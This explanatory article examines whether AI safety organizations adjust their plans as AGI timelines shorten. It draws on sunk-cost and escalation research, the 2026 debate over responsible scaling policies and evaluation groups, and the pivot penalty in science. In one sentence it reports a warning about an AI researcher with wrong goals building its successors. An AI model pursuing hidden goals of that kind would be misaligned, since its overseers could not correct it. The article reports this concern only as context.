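# Organizational Inertia and Sunk Costs in AI Safety Groups

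## What it means for a group to keep its strategy after its timelines shorten

Organizational inertia is a persistent tendency to keep core activities unchanged when circumstances or beliefs have changed. Researchers have long studied it in firms and public bodies. In groups that work on the risks of advanced AI, it can arise when they revise their forecasts. Many of these groups now say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, may arrive sooner than they had thought. Yet they often continue work they planned when they expected it later. Sometimes this is a failure to adapt and sometimes it is the right decision, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

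A hypothetical institute of ten people has started an eight-year program to develop a method for identifying a neural network's goals from its internal workings. It plans to spend three years building the tools, two testing them on small models, and three testing them on the largest models and persuading AI companies to adopt the method as a standard check. The institute's theory of change is the chain of steps from this research to a company holding back a dangerous system. When the staff wrote the plan, they expected AGI in about fifteen years. One year into the program, after a series of surprising results, they expect it in four.

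A group's timelines are a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, and the single year people quote is usually the median, the date by which they put the chance at 50%. Suppose the program needs seven more years, and its staff now put 50% on AGI within four years and 70% within seven. When they wrote the plan, they put perhaps 15% on AGI arriving before the program ended. The chance that the method is ready in time has therefore fallen from 85% to 30%. If a finished method is worth V before AGI and almost nothing afterwards, the program's expected value has fallen from about 0.85V to 0.30V, although the research itself hasn't changed.

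The method would be worth little after AGI arrives because the institute wants to influence choices that companies make while they build the first such systems, and by then the companies will have made them. AI that can do research might also work out the method by itself, and there could be little time left for corrections. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn about the consequences if a company uses an AI researcher with the wrong goals to build that AI's successors. A check that arrives three years after that point is of little help. "Almost nothing" is still an exaggeration, because late work keeps some of its value if AGI changes the world slowly. Someone who expects a slow transition should therefore discount it less.

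The institute could drop the program and test the models that companies are releasing now. That would be a strategy pivot, a change in a group's main line of work, whereas moving the trials from one family of models to another would be a change of emphasis. The first year's salaries and computing, say $1.5 million, are a sunk cost. No present choice can recover that money, so it should not affect the decision, though experiments suggest that sunk costs often do. The switching costs are retraining the specialists, half a year of reduced output, and the loss of a grant that pays only for the original program. These are a valid reason to hesitate because they lie in the future and depend on what the institute decides. The two kinds of cost are easy to confuse because the same year can contribute to both. The money is gone, but the skill that the staff gained with it makes the old program cheaper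 to continue.

### When persistence counts as inertia

Suppose the institute carries on with its program. That counts as inertia only if all of these hold:

1. The staff's belief about timelines really changed.
2. The new belief favors other work.
3. The institute could do that other work.
4. Continuing is not better on its merits.

A public statement is weak evidence of a changed belief. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the podcast from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, judges that the hype of early 2025 "ran a touch ahead of what people actually believed." The example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its writers expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the scenario. Newspapers then compared the scenario's dates, which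 were the ones the writers thought most likely, with a later forecast of a different kind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out to correct this mistake.

A group's timelines are harder to identify than a person's because its members may disagree. The director may expect AGI in five years while half the researchers expect it in twenty. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named forecasters individually because an aggregate forecast can move simply because different people are now forecasting. Likewise, an institute's average can move after it hires several people, even if nobody there has changed their mind. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a group that expects governments to slow development can quote those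 dates while having longer timelines itself.

Whether shorter timelines favor switching to other work depends on what a group is already doing. The leader of PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on building more powerful models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most timeline updates make no difference to someone with a strong intervention, and that a plan upset by every small update is probably too fragile. This seems right for a campaign like PauseAI's, because its demand is the same with four years to go as with fifteen, and a group that keeps making it shows no inertia. The leader concedes that not every policy proposal is so robust. The invented institute's program clearly isn't, because it has a fixed length and pays off at the end, though a move from fifteen years to fourteen would hardly affect it.

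A commenter on Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well if AGI turns out to be further off, but thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer worse if AGI comes sooner. If so, even a substantial minority probability of short timelines could be enough to affect a group's plans. This is one person's judgment, without data, and the commenter has some sympathy for the counterargument that work on making a good future better, as opposed to averting a catastrophe, may have more leverage when there is more time.

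The requirement that the group could do the other work excludes groups that are unable to switch. Ten theorists may have no way to test frontier models within four years. If the institute's funder will not release the grant for anything else, and no other funder steps in, then the unchanged program is evidence about the funder. The line between being unable to switch and finding it difficult is blurry, and any difficulty short of inability belongs in the comparison of merits. That comparison weighs the future benefits and drawbacks of staying against those of switching, and staying can be the better choice. The staff may be several times better at the old work than they would be at the new, or the program may yield something usable in its third year. The forecast of shorter timelines may also reverse, as forecasts did twice between 2024 and 2026.

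### How stated timelines moved from 2024 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published the fullest first-hand record, which lists their past median AGI forecasts with dates. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than the definition above.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
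|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |

Timelines first shortened after OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was confident the company knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was three to five years away. Lifland's median forecast moved four years earlier between mid-2024 and April 2025, partly because AI scored higher than Lifland had guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. But in February 2025 Kokotajlo pushed a 2027 forecast back to 2028, convinced by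 a colleague's model and probably influenced by signs that gains from pretraining were slowing.

Forecasts for AGI moved later again in the second half of 2025. Metaculus forecasters had put strong AGI at July 2031 at the start of the year, and by the time Wiblin recorded the episode in January 2026 their forecast was November 2033. Wiblin's explanation is mostly technical. Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but the skill did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight. Over two-thirds of their improvement also appeared to come from longer thinking time, which companies did not have the chips to extend much further.

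In a second episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) largely withdrew the worry about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found that using AI for software tasks cost around 3% as much as human labor, even as the tasks grew. By then the mood had reversed. Programmers had discovered in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out sizable projects alone, and in July Wiblin estimated that the year's evidence had shortened his own timelines by about a year.

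AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company that had an automated coder would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians moved mainly because both forecasters now thought the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every tracked forecaster who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. In August, the same project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a small further change, and estimated that events were running at 70 to 90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario.

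In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest cause of the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Under the project's most aggressive model, an acceleration that large by then had less than a 4% chance. The new forecasts rely heavily on this one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Still, several simpler extrapolations in the same post also give dates between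 mid-2027 and mid-2028.

How much these swings excuse depends on how long the plan is. Suppose the invented institute's eight-year program runs from the start of 2025 to the end of 2032. Kokotajlo's median falls before the finish in every row of the table, so a staff that shared that view had no reason to relax in late 2025. Lifland's median moved from before the finish to well after it, then moved earlier again in the 2026 forecasts. A staff that followed Lifland and kept the program going through the winter of 2025 was acting on its beliefs at the time. Whether it showed inertia depends on what it did in 2026.

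Many informed people would not accept any of these dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Because these dates are conditional, someone who gave the median expert's answers would put only a 40% chance (0.8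 × 0.5) on AGI by 2050.

Definitions explain little of the gap, since the AI Futures Project's standard for AGI is at least as demanding. Timing explains some, because the survey predates the summer and autumn of 2026. Track records are also some evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd had been more bullish than most and still forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 94% by September. But the forecasts Todd scored were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, and Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, which is what most forecasters expected.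 A forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that replacing whole professions takes decades.

Whether a group is inert depends on whether its plans fit its own forecast. An institute whose staff sincerely share the median expert's view can run an eight-year program without being inert, even if they have seen a forecast of 2027. The charge applies to groups that say their timelines are four years but plan for fifteen.

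### Which groups

The question applies to three kinds of group. Research nonprofits, with their long programs and specialized staff, are the closest to the invented institute. Funders are the foundations and donors who pay for much of the field. Their strategies consist of priorities and grant terms, so a pivot means sending money to different work. Advocacy groups try to change public opinion and legislation. A demand for a pause now barely depends on timelines, while a plan to build support for a law over two election cycles depends on them heavily.

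Some of the best-documented cases, however, are teams inside AI companies, because those teams published their reasons for changing course or staying put. Nonprofits seldom do this in any detail. The evidence from company teams applies only partly to nonprofits. A company team's specialists face much the same retraining as an institute's and may be just as attached to the old work, but the team doesn't have to persuade a foundation before it changes direction, and an executive can reassign it quickly.

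## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

Suppose the director of the invented institute chose the eight-year program personally, defended it before the board and raised the money for it. A year later, the staff's timelines shorten from fifteen years to four. To drop the program now, the director would have to tell the same board that the first $1.5 million bought little, and might look like a poor judge of research. To avoid this, the director hires more researchers to finish sooner, and so commits more money after the news turned bad. The director then starts to suspect that the new forecasts are hype, and finds the early results more promising than they seemed a month ago. When more bad news arrives, the director has two years of spending to defend.

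Organization researchers use "escalation of commitment" to mean putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. One cause is the sunk-cost effect, which is being more willing to continue because of what one has already spent. Another is the wish to justify an earlier choice. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because the person who made the choice is usually the person who spent the money.

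Hiring more people may be worth the money if a larger staff could finish in five years instead of seven, since the chance of finishing before AGI would rise from 30% to a little over 40% by the staff's own forecast. It becomes escalation when nobody asks what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Shorter timelines are also unusual as bad news, because the director can still truthfully report good progress every quarter.

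Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, offers one reason why past spending has this effect. A second loss hurts less than the first. Suppose the director feels a loss as its square root, in millions of dollars. Stopping now means a certain loss of $1.5 million, which feels like √1.5 ≈ 1.22. Continuing costs another $1.5 million, with a 30% chance of results worth $3 million, which would cancel the whole loss, and a 70% chance of leaving the institute down $3 million. That gamble feels like 0.7 × √3 ≈ 1.21, slightly less painful than stopping. A newcomer who has spent nothing sees a 30% chance of gaining $1.5 million and a 70% chance of losing $1.5 million, and declines. Both face the same future costs and benefits, and the investment loses $0.6 million on average.

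### The founding experiments

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) had 240 business students play an executive allocating research money. Half chose which of a company's two divisions should get $10 million, and the other half read that a predecessor had made this choice. Everyone then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $8 million to $9.5 million in the other three groups. If the students had only thought that a struggling division needed more help, those who inherited the bad choice would have given it about as much.

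Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, looked at the spending itself. One questionnaire asked people to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a plane that radar also cannot detect, and that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. Another group read that nothing had yet been spent and an employee had proposed putting $1 million into such a plane, with the same rival on the market. Only 10 of 60 agreed. In a follow-up, people who had already invested in the scenario put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, against 34% for those who had not. This fits the director's generous reading of the evidence, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to invest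 or came from the decision to do so.

Their theater study is better known because it involved real money. The first 60 people to ask for season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 paid $15, $13 or $8, in a predetermined random order. Those who paid less were told the discount was a promotion. All the buyers could see the same ten plays, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they attended. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, those with the $2 discount 3.32 and those with the $7 discount 3.29. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were small enough to be chance.

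This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. After Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples, each group had fewer than twenty members. They used one-sided tests, and neither comparison would have reached the standard significance threshold on the more usual two-sided test. If people attended because of the amount they had paid, it is also strange that a $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did.

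Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the behavior without explaining it. They proposed that people don't want to appear wasteful. One of their questionnaires resembles the situation of a group considering a pivot. A printing company has just spent $200,000 on new equipment when a bankrupt competitor offers it a press that is 50% faster than its own, at half the running cost, for $10,000. If the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 77% of respondents would buy the press, compared with 53% if it had gone on a new press. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of three studies on people's aversion to waste. In one of the two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

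Responsibility had a less certain effect in these questionnaires than in Staw's experiment. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline in the third person, 64% of respondents still chose to finish the plane, down from 85%. But when people chose between two ski trips booked for the same weekend, the results were about the same whether they had paid for the trips or won them. Knowing about the error also made little difference. Among students who had covered sunk costs in an economics course that semester, 20 of 61 chose the more expensive trip over the one they would enjoy more, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

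### How large the effect is, and when it vanishes

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 effect sizes from studies that varied how much money people had already spent. The average effect, measured as the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). It was 0.58 for decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, and 0.44 for decisions to keep funding a project, though this difference could be due to chance. An effect of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen person who has already spent money will be more willing to continue than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

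Estimates of the sunk cost effect vary across studies far more than sampling error would produce. In a treasure-hunting computer game, players mostly disregarded what they had paid to sail to each island. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households bought a water purifier at different prices, and there was no sign that those who paid more used it more. One study found no effect among people familiar with the kind of decision they faced. On average, though, training in economics made no reliable difference.

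The sunk cost effect changes with time in a way that is unhelpful for research programs. Roth and colleagues found that for things already paid for, the effect fades over time after payment, which matches the second half of the theater season. For decisions to keep funding a project, the effect was stronger when a long time separated the first investment from the next. They caution that budgets tend to grow as a project goes on, and that the elapsed time may itself count as an investment. Still, an eight-year program involves many decisions about whether to keep funding it.

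Most participants in the meta-analysis were students making hypothetical choices. Only three samples consisted of non-students trained in economic decision-making, who are closer to a foundation's program officer or a nonprofit's director. Non-students showed a somewhat smaller effect in decisions about whether to continue a project, but the difference was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis also excluded studies of time and effort unless they put a wage on them, though time and effort are much of what a research group invests.

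*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments in which the sunk cost was effort. Participants were more likely to persist after working on something themselves, even when stopping wasted nothing, and also after a partner had done the work. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decisions. A new researcher at the institute might therefore feel bound by a colleague's three years of work on a program the researcher didn't choose, and staff might be slower to stop because their colleagues can see what they decide.

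Spending is only one of many influences on escalation. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed over 35 years of research and compared the many proposed influences. Staw proposed that people escalate to justify their own earlier choices, but how much they do so is now less clear than textbooks tend to suggest. Białek and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat Staw's experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the projects that looked more promising. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) obtained mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

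There is better evidence that people stick with a project because of money already spent than because they made the original choice. An outsider who knows only that a director founded a program can expect the director to be somewhat biased toward keeping it, but this is weak evidence that keeping it is a mistake.

### What happens when the leader changes

If people escalate to protect their own decisions, a successor who never made those decisions should find it easier to reverse them. Banks are a good place to test this because they must quantify their bad loans. A provision for loan losses is money set aside for loans the bank expects borrowers not to repay, and a write-off removes a bad loan from its books. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found, in nine years of data from 132 California banks, that turnover among senior executives predicted both. Provisions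 and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the alternative explanation that bad loans led to executives' departures and the losses would have been recorded anyway.

A bank might still replace its chief because it wants a change of policy, and then the change would follow whether or not the old chief had been protecting anything. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids much of this problem by studying Indian banks whose chiefs left only because they had reached retirement age. The new chiefs also raised provisions, and they cut lending. Chulkov and Barron, in *Escalation of commitment and CEO departures*, found a similar pattern in more than 3,000 American firms between 1992 and 2018, whose published accounts changed significantly after a chief executive left. Their sample covers many more kinds of business, but the departures were unplanned, so the boards may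 already have wanted a new course.

None of these studies can measure the old chief's motives, and a new chief has a selfish reason to declare losses early, since the predecessor gets the blame and later results look better by comparison. The studies therefore support the claim that new leaders are more willing to admit old losses, but they are weaker evidence about why. The reason may not matter much for predicting what an organization will do, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the new leader is right, because someone who gains by blaming a predecessor may abandon sound programs along with bad ones.

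Two AI safety groups seem at first to fit the pattern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for theoretical research on making advanced AI safe, appointed a new chief executive in October 2023 and announced a shift toward policy and public communication in January 2024. 80,000 Hours changed its chief executive in 2024 and announced in 2025 that it would focus on AGI.

Two cases are weak evidence. If such groups change leaders about once every five years, a pivot on a random date has about a 45% chance of falling within 18 months before or after a change of leader, and two pivots would both do so about one time in five. A fair test would also include groups that changed leaders and kept their strategy, and groups that pivoted under the same leaders, as an interpretability team at Google DeepMind did. MIRI is also a weak example because its outgoing executive director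 stayed on as president and backed the new course, so the people most responsible for the old program helped to end it.

### When the reason changes and the program stays

Escalation is easy to see in the experiments because the same project gets more money for the same purpose. A group can also keep a program by finding it a new purpose. When the original reason weakens, the staff ask what else the work is good for, and it usually does have another use. Nobody has to defend a failed plan or ask for extra money, but the group may not compare the new purpose with other uses of the same people.

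Critics made roughly this charge in 2026 against organizations that evaluate AI models. Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. A company would promise that if a model reached a given dangerous capability, it would delay the model until certain safeguards were in place. These promises became known as if-then commitments, and evaluations were meant to show when a model had reached such a capability. Anthropic was the first large developer to adopt such a policy. On February 24, 2026, it released a new version that dropped the promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main argument is that slowing down alone would let less responsible developers take the lead.

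Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, had led the revision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted a long criticism in the comments there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By his account, the field had to choose around 2023 between asking governments to slow AI directly and asking companies for conditional promises. Most of its resources, perhaps 60% of talent and funding, went to the conditional plan, and much of that went to METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. The plan failed when companies and governments did not bind themselves, and the evaluation groups shifted toward informing policymakers and the public. Much of the talent and money stayed, though it had come for the conditional plan. Habryka did not think this was entirely bad, and was glad that people had considered beforehand what the groups could do if the plan failed.

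Karnofsky replied that the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments and attracted more resources at almost every point. Evaluations have other benefits, and most people who work on AI safety work on neither. Karnofsky also disputed that the if-then approach had failed, since SB 53 (a California law on frontier AI) and the European Union's code of practice both contain elements of it. Karnofsky thought that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave.

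Habryka conceded that METR's evaluation work predated the commitments but thought that evaluations became the popular thing to work on only when the commitments did. This view, of which Habryka was not overwhelmingly confident, was based on memories of talking to people who were considering joining METR or Apollo and of assessing grants to both, in which the case for scaling policies seemed central. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), similarly recalled that the point of backing evaluation groups was to supply the "if" that would trigger a "then". The two recollections are hardly independent, because Mowshowitz has long taken part in the same discussions.

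Habryka wrote that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around the policy, and that almost half of the field's safety talent worked there. After Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound remotely right, Habryka withdrew the first estimate and put the share of Anthropic's work due to the policy at 15 to 20%. The revision makes his 60% figure for the whole field look too high as a statement about where people went. If Anthropic has half of the talent and a fifth of it was doing this work, the company contributes ten percentage points, and nearly everyone elsewhere would have to have done such work for the total to reach 60%. This arithmetic does not refute the figure, because the figure also covers funding and Habryka may have meant it to leave out the AI companies.

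METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also joined the discussion, and wrote that METR's theory of change had stayed much the same throughout its existence. It was to keep the world from being taken by surprise and to provide independent experts who can answer how dangerous current AI systems are. Barnes added that this memory might be unreliable, and that it would not be very surprising to have put more weight on conditional commitments in the past. On whether METR had drawn people away from other safety work, Barnes first wrote that only two or three current employees had worked on technical AI safety before. After another commenter listed fourteen with some history in the field, Barnes admitted to overstating the point and narrowed it to full-time technical jobs. If few of METR's staff would otherwise have done safety research, the field loses less by keeping them on evaluations than Habryka supposes.

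All of the main participants have something to protect. Karnofsky helped design the original plan, and Habryka had argued against it in 2023. Karnofsky is an imperfect example of escalation because he has publicly given up the plan's central promise. The evaluation groups also seem to have changed course. Another commenter thought both had moved well away from the if-then strategy at least a year earlier, although Habryka was unsure what METR had moved to.

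Documents from the time would settle much of this. Grant applications and funders' internal assessments from 2022 to 2025 would show which reasons persuaded donors, and job advertisements and applicants' letters would show which persuaded staff. If the groups' budgets and hiring grew quickly before METR and Karnofsky began promoting scaling policies in 2023, Karnofsky's account is probably right. If most of the growth came afterwards and the grant applications relied on if-then commitments, Habryka's probably is. Surveying staff now would be a poor substitute, because people tend to remember joining for the reason that still holds.

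Even if Habryka is right about why the money came, continued funding may be justified. METR's measurements have become important to people who forecast AI progress, including the AI Futures Project. It is a separate question whether better forecasts reduce the danger, or whether the same staff could do more good elsewhere. The question about the radar-proof plane suggests a test. A funder could describe METR's or Apollo's present work as a new proposal, with its current rationale and full cost, and ask reviewers who do not know its history whether they would back it at its current size. The test would be hard to run because most reviewers in this field would recognize METR from a single sentence, but funders could at least ask themselves the same question before each renewal. If they would fund the work as a new proposal, its original purpose no longer matters to the decision.

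## Specialized expertise and the cost of retraining researchers

Suppose a funder runs this test on the invented institute and asks who could best carry out its program if it were a new proposal. The best candidates would probably be the ten people already there, because they have spent a year learning how. Their skill is a legitimate reason to continue, unlike the $1.5 million spent that year.

Some parts of a researcher's expertise lose value faster than others as the work moves away from the old subject. General programming skill stays useful after almost any move within AI research. Software that the institute wrote to trace a network's goals will help it test released models only if the testers look inside those models. Coauthors in the old subject may have no interest in the new one. Judgment probably transfers worst, because it comes largely from remembered failures in one subject.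 In that subject, an experienced researcher can tell in an hour that a promising result is an artifact of the method, while a newcomer loses a month to it.

The shorter timelines that make the old program look worse also mean that retraining takes up a larger share of the remaining time. If the staff need six months to learn new work, they lose about 3% of a fifteen-year horizon but an eighth of a four-year one. If they need two years, they lose half of the four-year horizon. To weigh the two effects, the director needs to know how steeply performance falls with distance from the old subject. A very large study examines something close to that.

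### The pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) compares each new piece of research with the same person's earlier work. The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025). The "pivot penalty" is the fall in impact as researchers move further from their earlier work. Here a pivot is the distance between a paper and the researcher's previous work, so every paper has one, whereas a group makes a strategy pivot only rarely.

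The measure uses the journals that a paper cites. Let P be a list of how often the researcher's papers from the past three years cited each journal, and let N be the same list for the new paper. Then:

pivot = 1 − (P · N) / (|P| × |N|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which depends on the mix of journals and ignores how many references there are in total. A pivot of 0 means that the new paper cites journals in the same proportions as the old work, and a pivot of 1 means that it cites none of the same journals. Suppose an interpretability researcher's references look like this:

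| Journal | Past three years | New paper |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 80 | 30 |
| Neuroscience | 60 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 | 40 |

To get P · N, multiply the two numbers in each row and add the results: 80 × 30 + 60 × 0 + 0 × 40 = 2,400. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squares, so |P| = √(80² + 60²) = 100 and |N| = √(30² + 40²) = 50. The similarity is 2,400 / (100 × 50) = 0.48, and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. This is slightly smaller than the median pivot in 2020, which was 0.60 excluding papers on COVID-19, even though more than half of the new references are to a journal the researcher had never cited.

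Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The hit rate fell steadily from 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots to 2.2% for those with the largest. Part of this 5.2-point gap arises because different people write the two kinds of paper, but about three-quarters of it (3.9 points) remains when comparing papers by the same researcher. A researcher's closest work was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be a hit than that person's other papers, and the most distant work was 1.8 points less likely.

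Whether a gap of this size should stop a group from switching depends on how much better the new work is. A very rough calculation can use hit rates as a measure of value. A researcher whose usual hit rate is 5% would get 7.1% on the closest work and 3.2% on the most distant, a ratio of about 2.2. The raw figures give a ratio of 3.4. Shorter timelines cut the expected value of the institute's program from 0.85V to 0.30V. Suppose experienced testers could produce 0.85V by testing released models with the same money. If the institute's staff faced the full penalty, they would produce about 0.38V at the first ratio and should switch, but only 0.25V at the second and should stay. Their move is well short of the largest possible, so the real penalty is probably smaller than either ratio implies, which favors switching.

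The penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 scientific fields and 91% of the 127 patent classes, and in science it has grown steeper over five decades. Hill and colleagues also found little sign of outsiders who fail often but occasionally make a breakthrough. Papers with large pivots were even rarer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of cited work than among the top 5%.

### Why distance costs so much

Researchers might do worse in a new subject only because nobody there knows them. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal, which keeps the readership constant. The penalty for changing subjects was about 28% less steep in this comparison, so reputation seems to explain some of it, but well under half. The penalty was slightly stronger for researchers later in their careers, who have more reputation to lose, but it was still strong for beginners.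 It also appeared among people with no stake in academic circles. Patents were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Judging by share prices when patents were issued, investors valued the patents furthest from their inventors' earlier work 29% below the closest.

The rest of the penalty seems to come from missing knowledge. High-pivot papers were more likely to combine earlier work in ways unusual for science as a whole, as people hope newcomers will. But they drew much less on the standard combinations that make up most of a successful paper's references. A theorist who starts testing AI models may have an original idea for a test but not know the standard reasons such tests give misleading results.

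A weakness of these comparisons is that researchers choose when to move. Someone whose ideas have run out may both pivot and write worse papers, and the pivot would wrongly appear to be the cause. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed people out of a subject. They followed more than 140,000 researchers who had cited one of about 13,500 retracted papers before its retraction, excluding those who had written the retracted papers. The control group had cited other papers from the same journals and years. Over the next four years, the affected researchers' average pivot rose by 2.5 percentage points relative to the control group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper several times, the average pivot rose by 3.7 points and the hit rate fell by 0.7.

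The retraction study makes it less likely that the penalty arises because researchers who move have run out of ideas, but the loss it found is suspiciously large. If impact fell in a straight line from the smallest pivots to the largest, an extra 2.5 points of pivot would lower the hit rate by about 0.13 points, a third of the drop the study found. Moves made under pressure may go worse than moves people choose, which would be bad news for a group that changes course because of a forecast. Or a retraction may do harm apart from the move, for instance by undermining results the researcher had already built on the retracted paper. In that case the study overstates the harm from the move itself.

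The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into a new subject. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers concerned COVID-19, and their median pivot was 0.82. These papers had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by its journal's past hit rate. COVID-19 papers did much better than others with the same pivot size, as one would expect given the demand for them. But papers with larger pivots still did worse, and because most COVID-19 papers had large pivots, the penalty mostly canceled the advantage. On average, the 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in journals with lower hit rates than did papers on other subjects with a median pivot or less.

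Teams working on COVID-19 were about 28% larger than usual for their fields and included more first-time coauthors. Larger teams and new coauthors were associated with higher impact, but controlling for both, along with funding, career stage and productivity, reduced the penalty only slightly.

For a safety group, the pandemic is probably the closer comparison, because shorter timelines make other subjects more urgent without discrediting the old one. The pandemic evidence suggests that urgent demand can roughly offset what researchers lose by making a large move, with little net gain. But journals rewarded urgent work with publication, and a safety group that moves to an urgent problem has no such automatic reward, since its work has to be good enough to change what a company or government does.

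### What the penalty leaves open

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an unnamed reviewer praised the working paper's data and the breadth of its framework but suggested that the results might also reflect the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, or the choice to measure distance by journals instead of fields. The distance measure seems the least worrying, because Hill and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with fields. Journals' preferences cannot explain the fall in the market value of patents. Timing is harder to dismiss. Counting citations over longer or shorter periods made little difference, but this shows only that a given paper does not catch up, and the researcher still might.

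How long the penalty for changing subjects lasts matters a great deal to a group with only four years to work. The study's main measure compares a paper only with the researcher's previous three years of work, so someone who moves to a new subject and stays there will soon be counted as making only small pivots. The study therefore shows what the first papers after a move are like, and its results are consistent with a penalty that lasts one year or ten. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher whose pivot fails should give up or persist. The reviewer also thought that the study had underexplored the benefits of pivoting, and a slow recovery after a poor start would be one of them.

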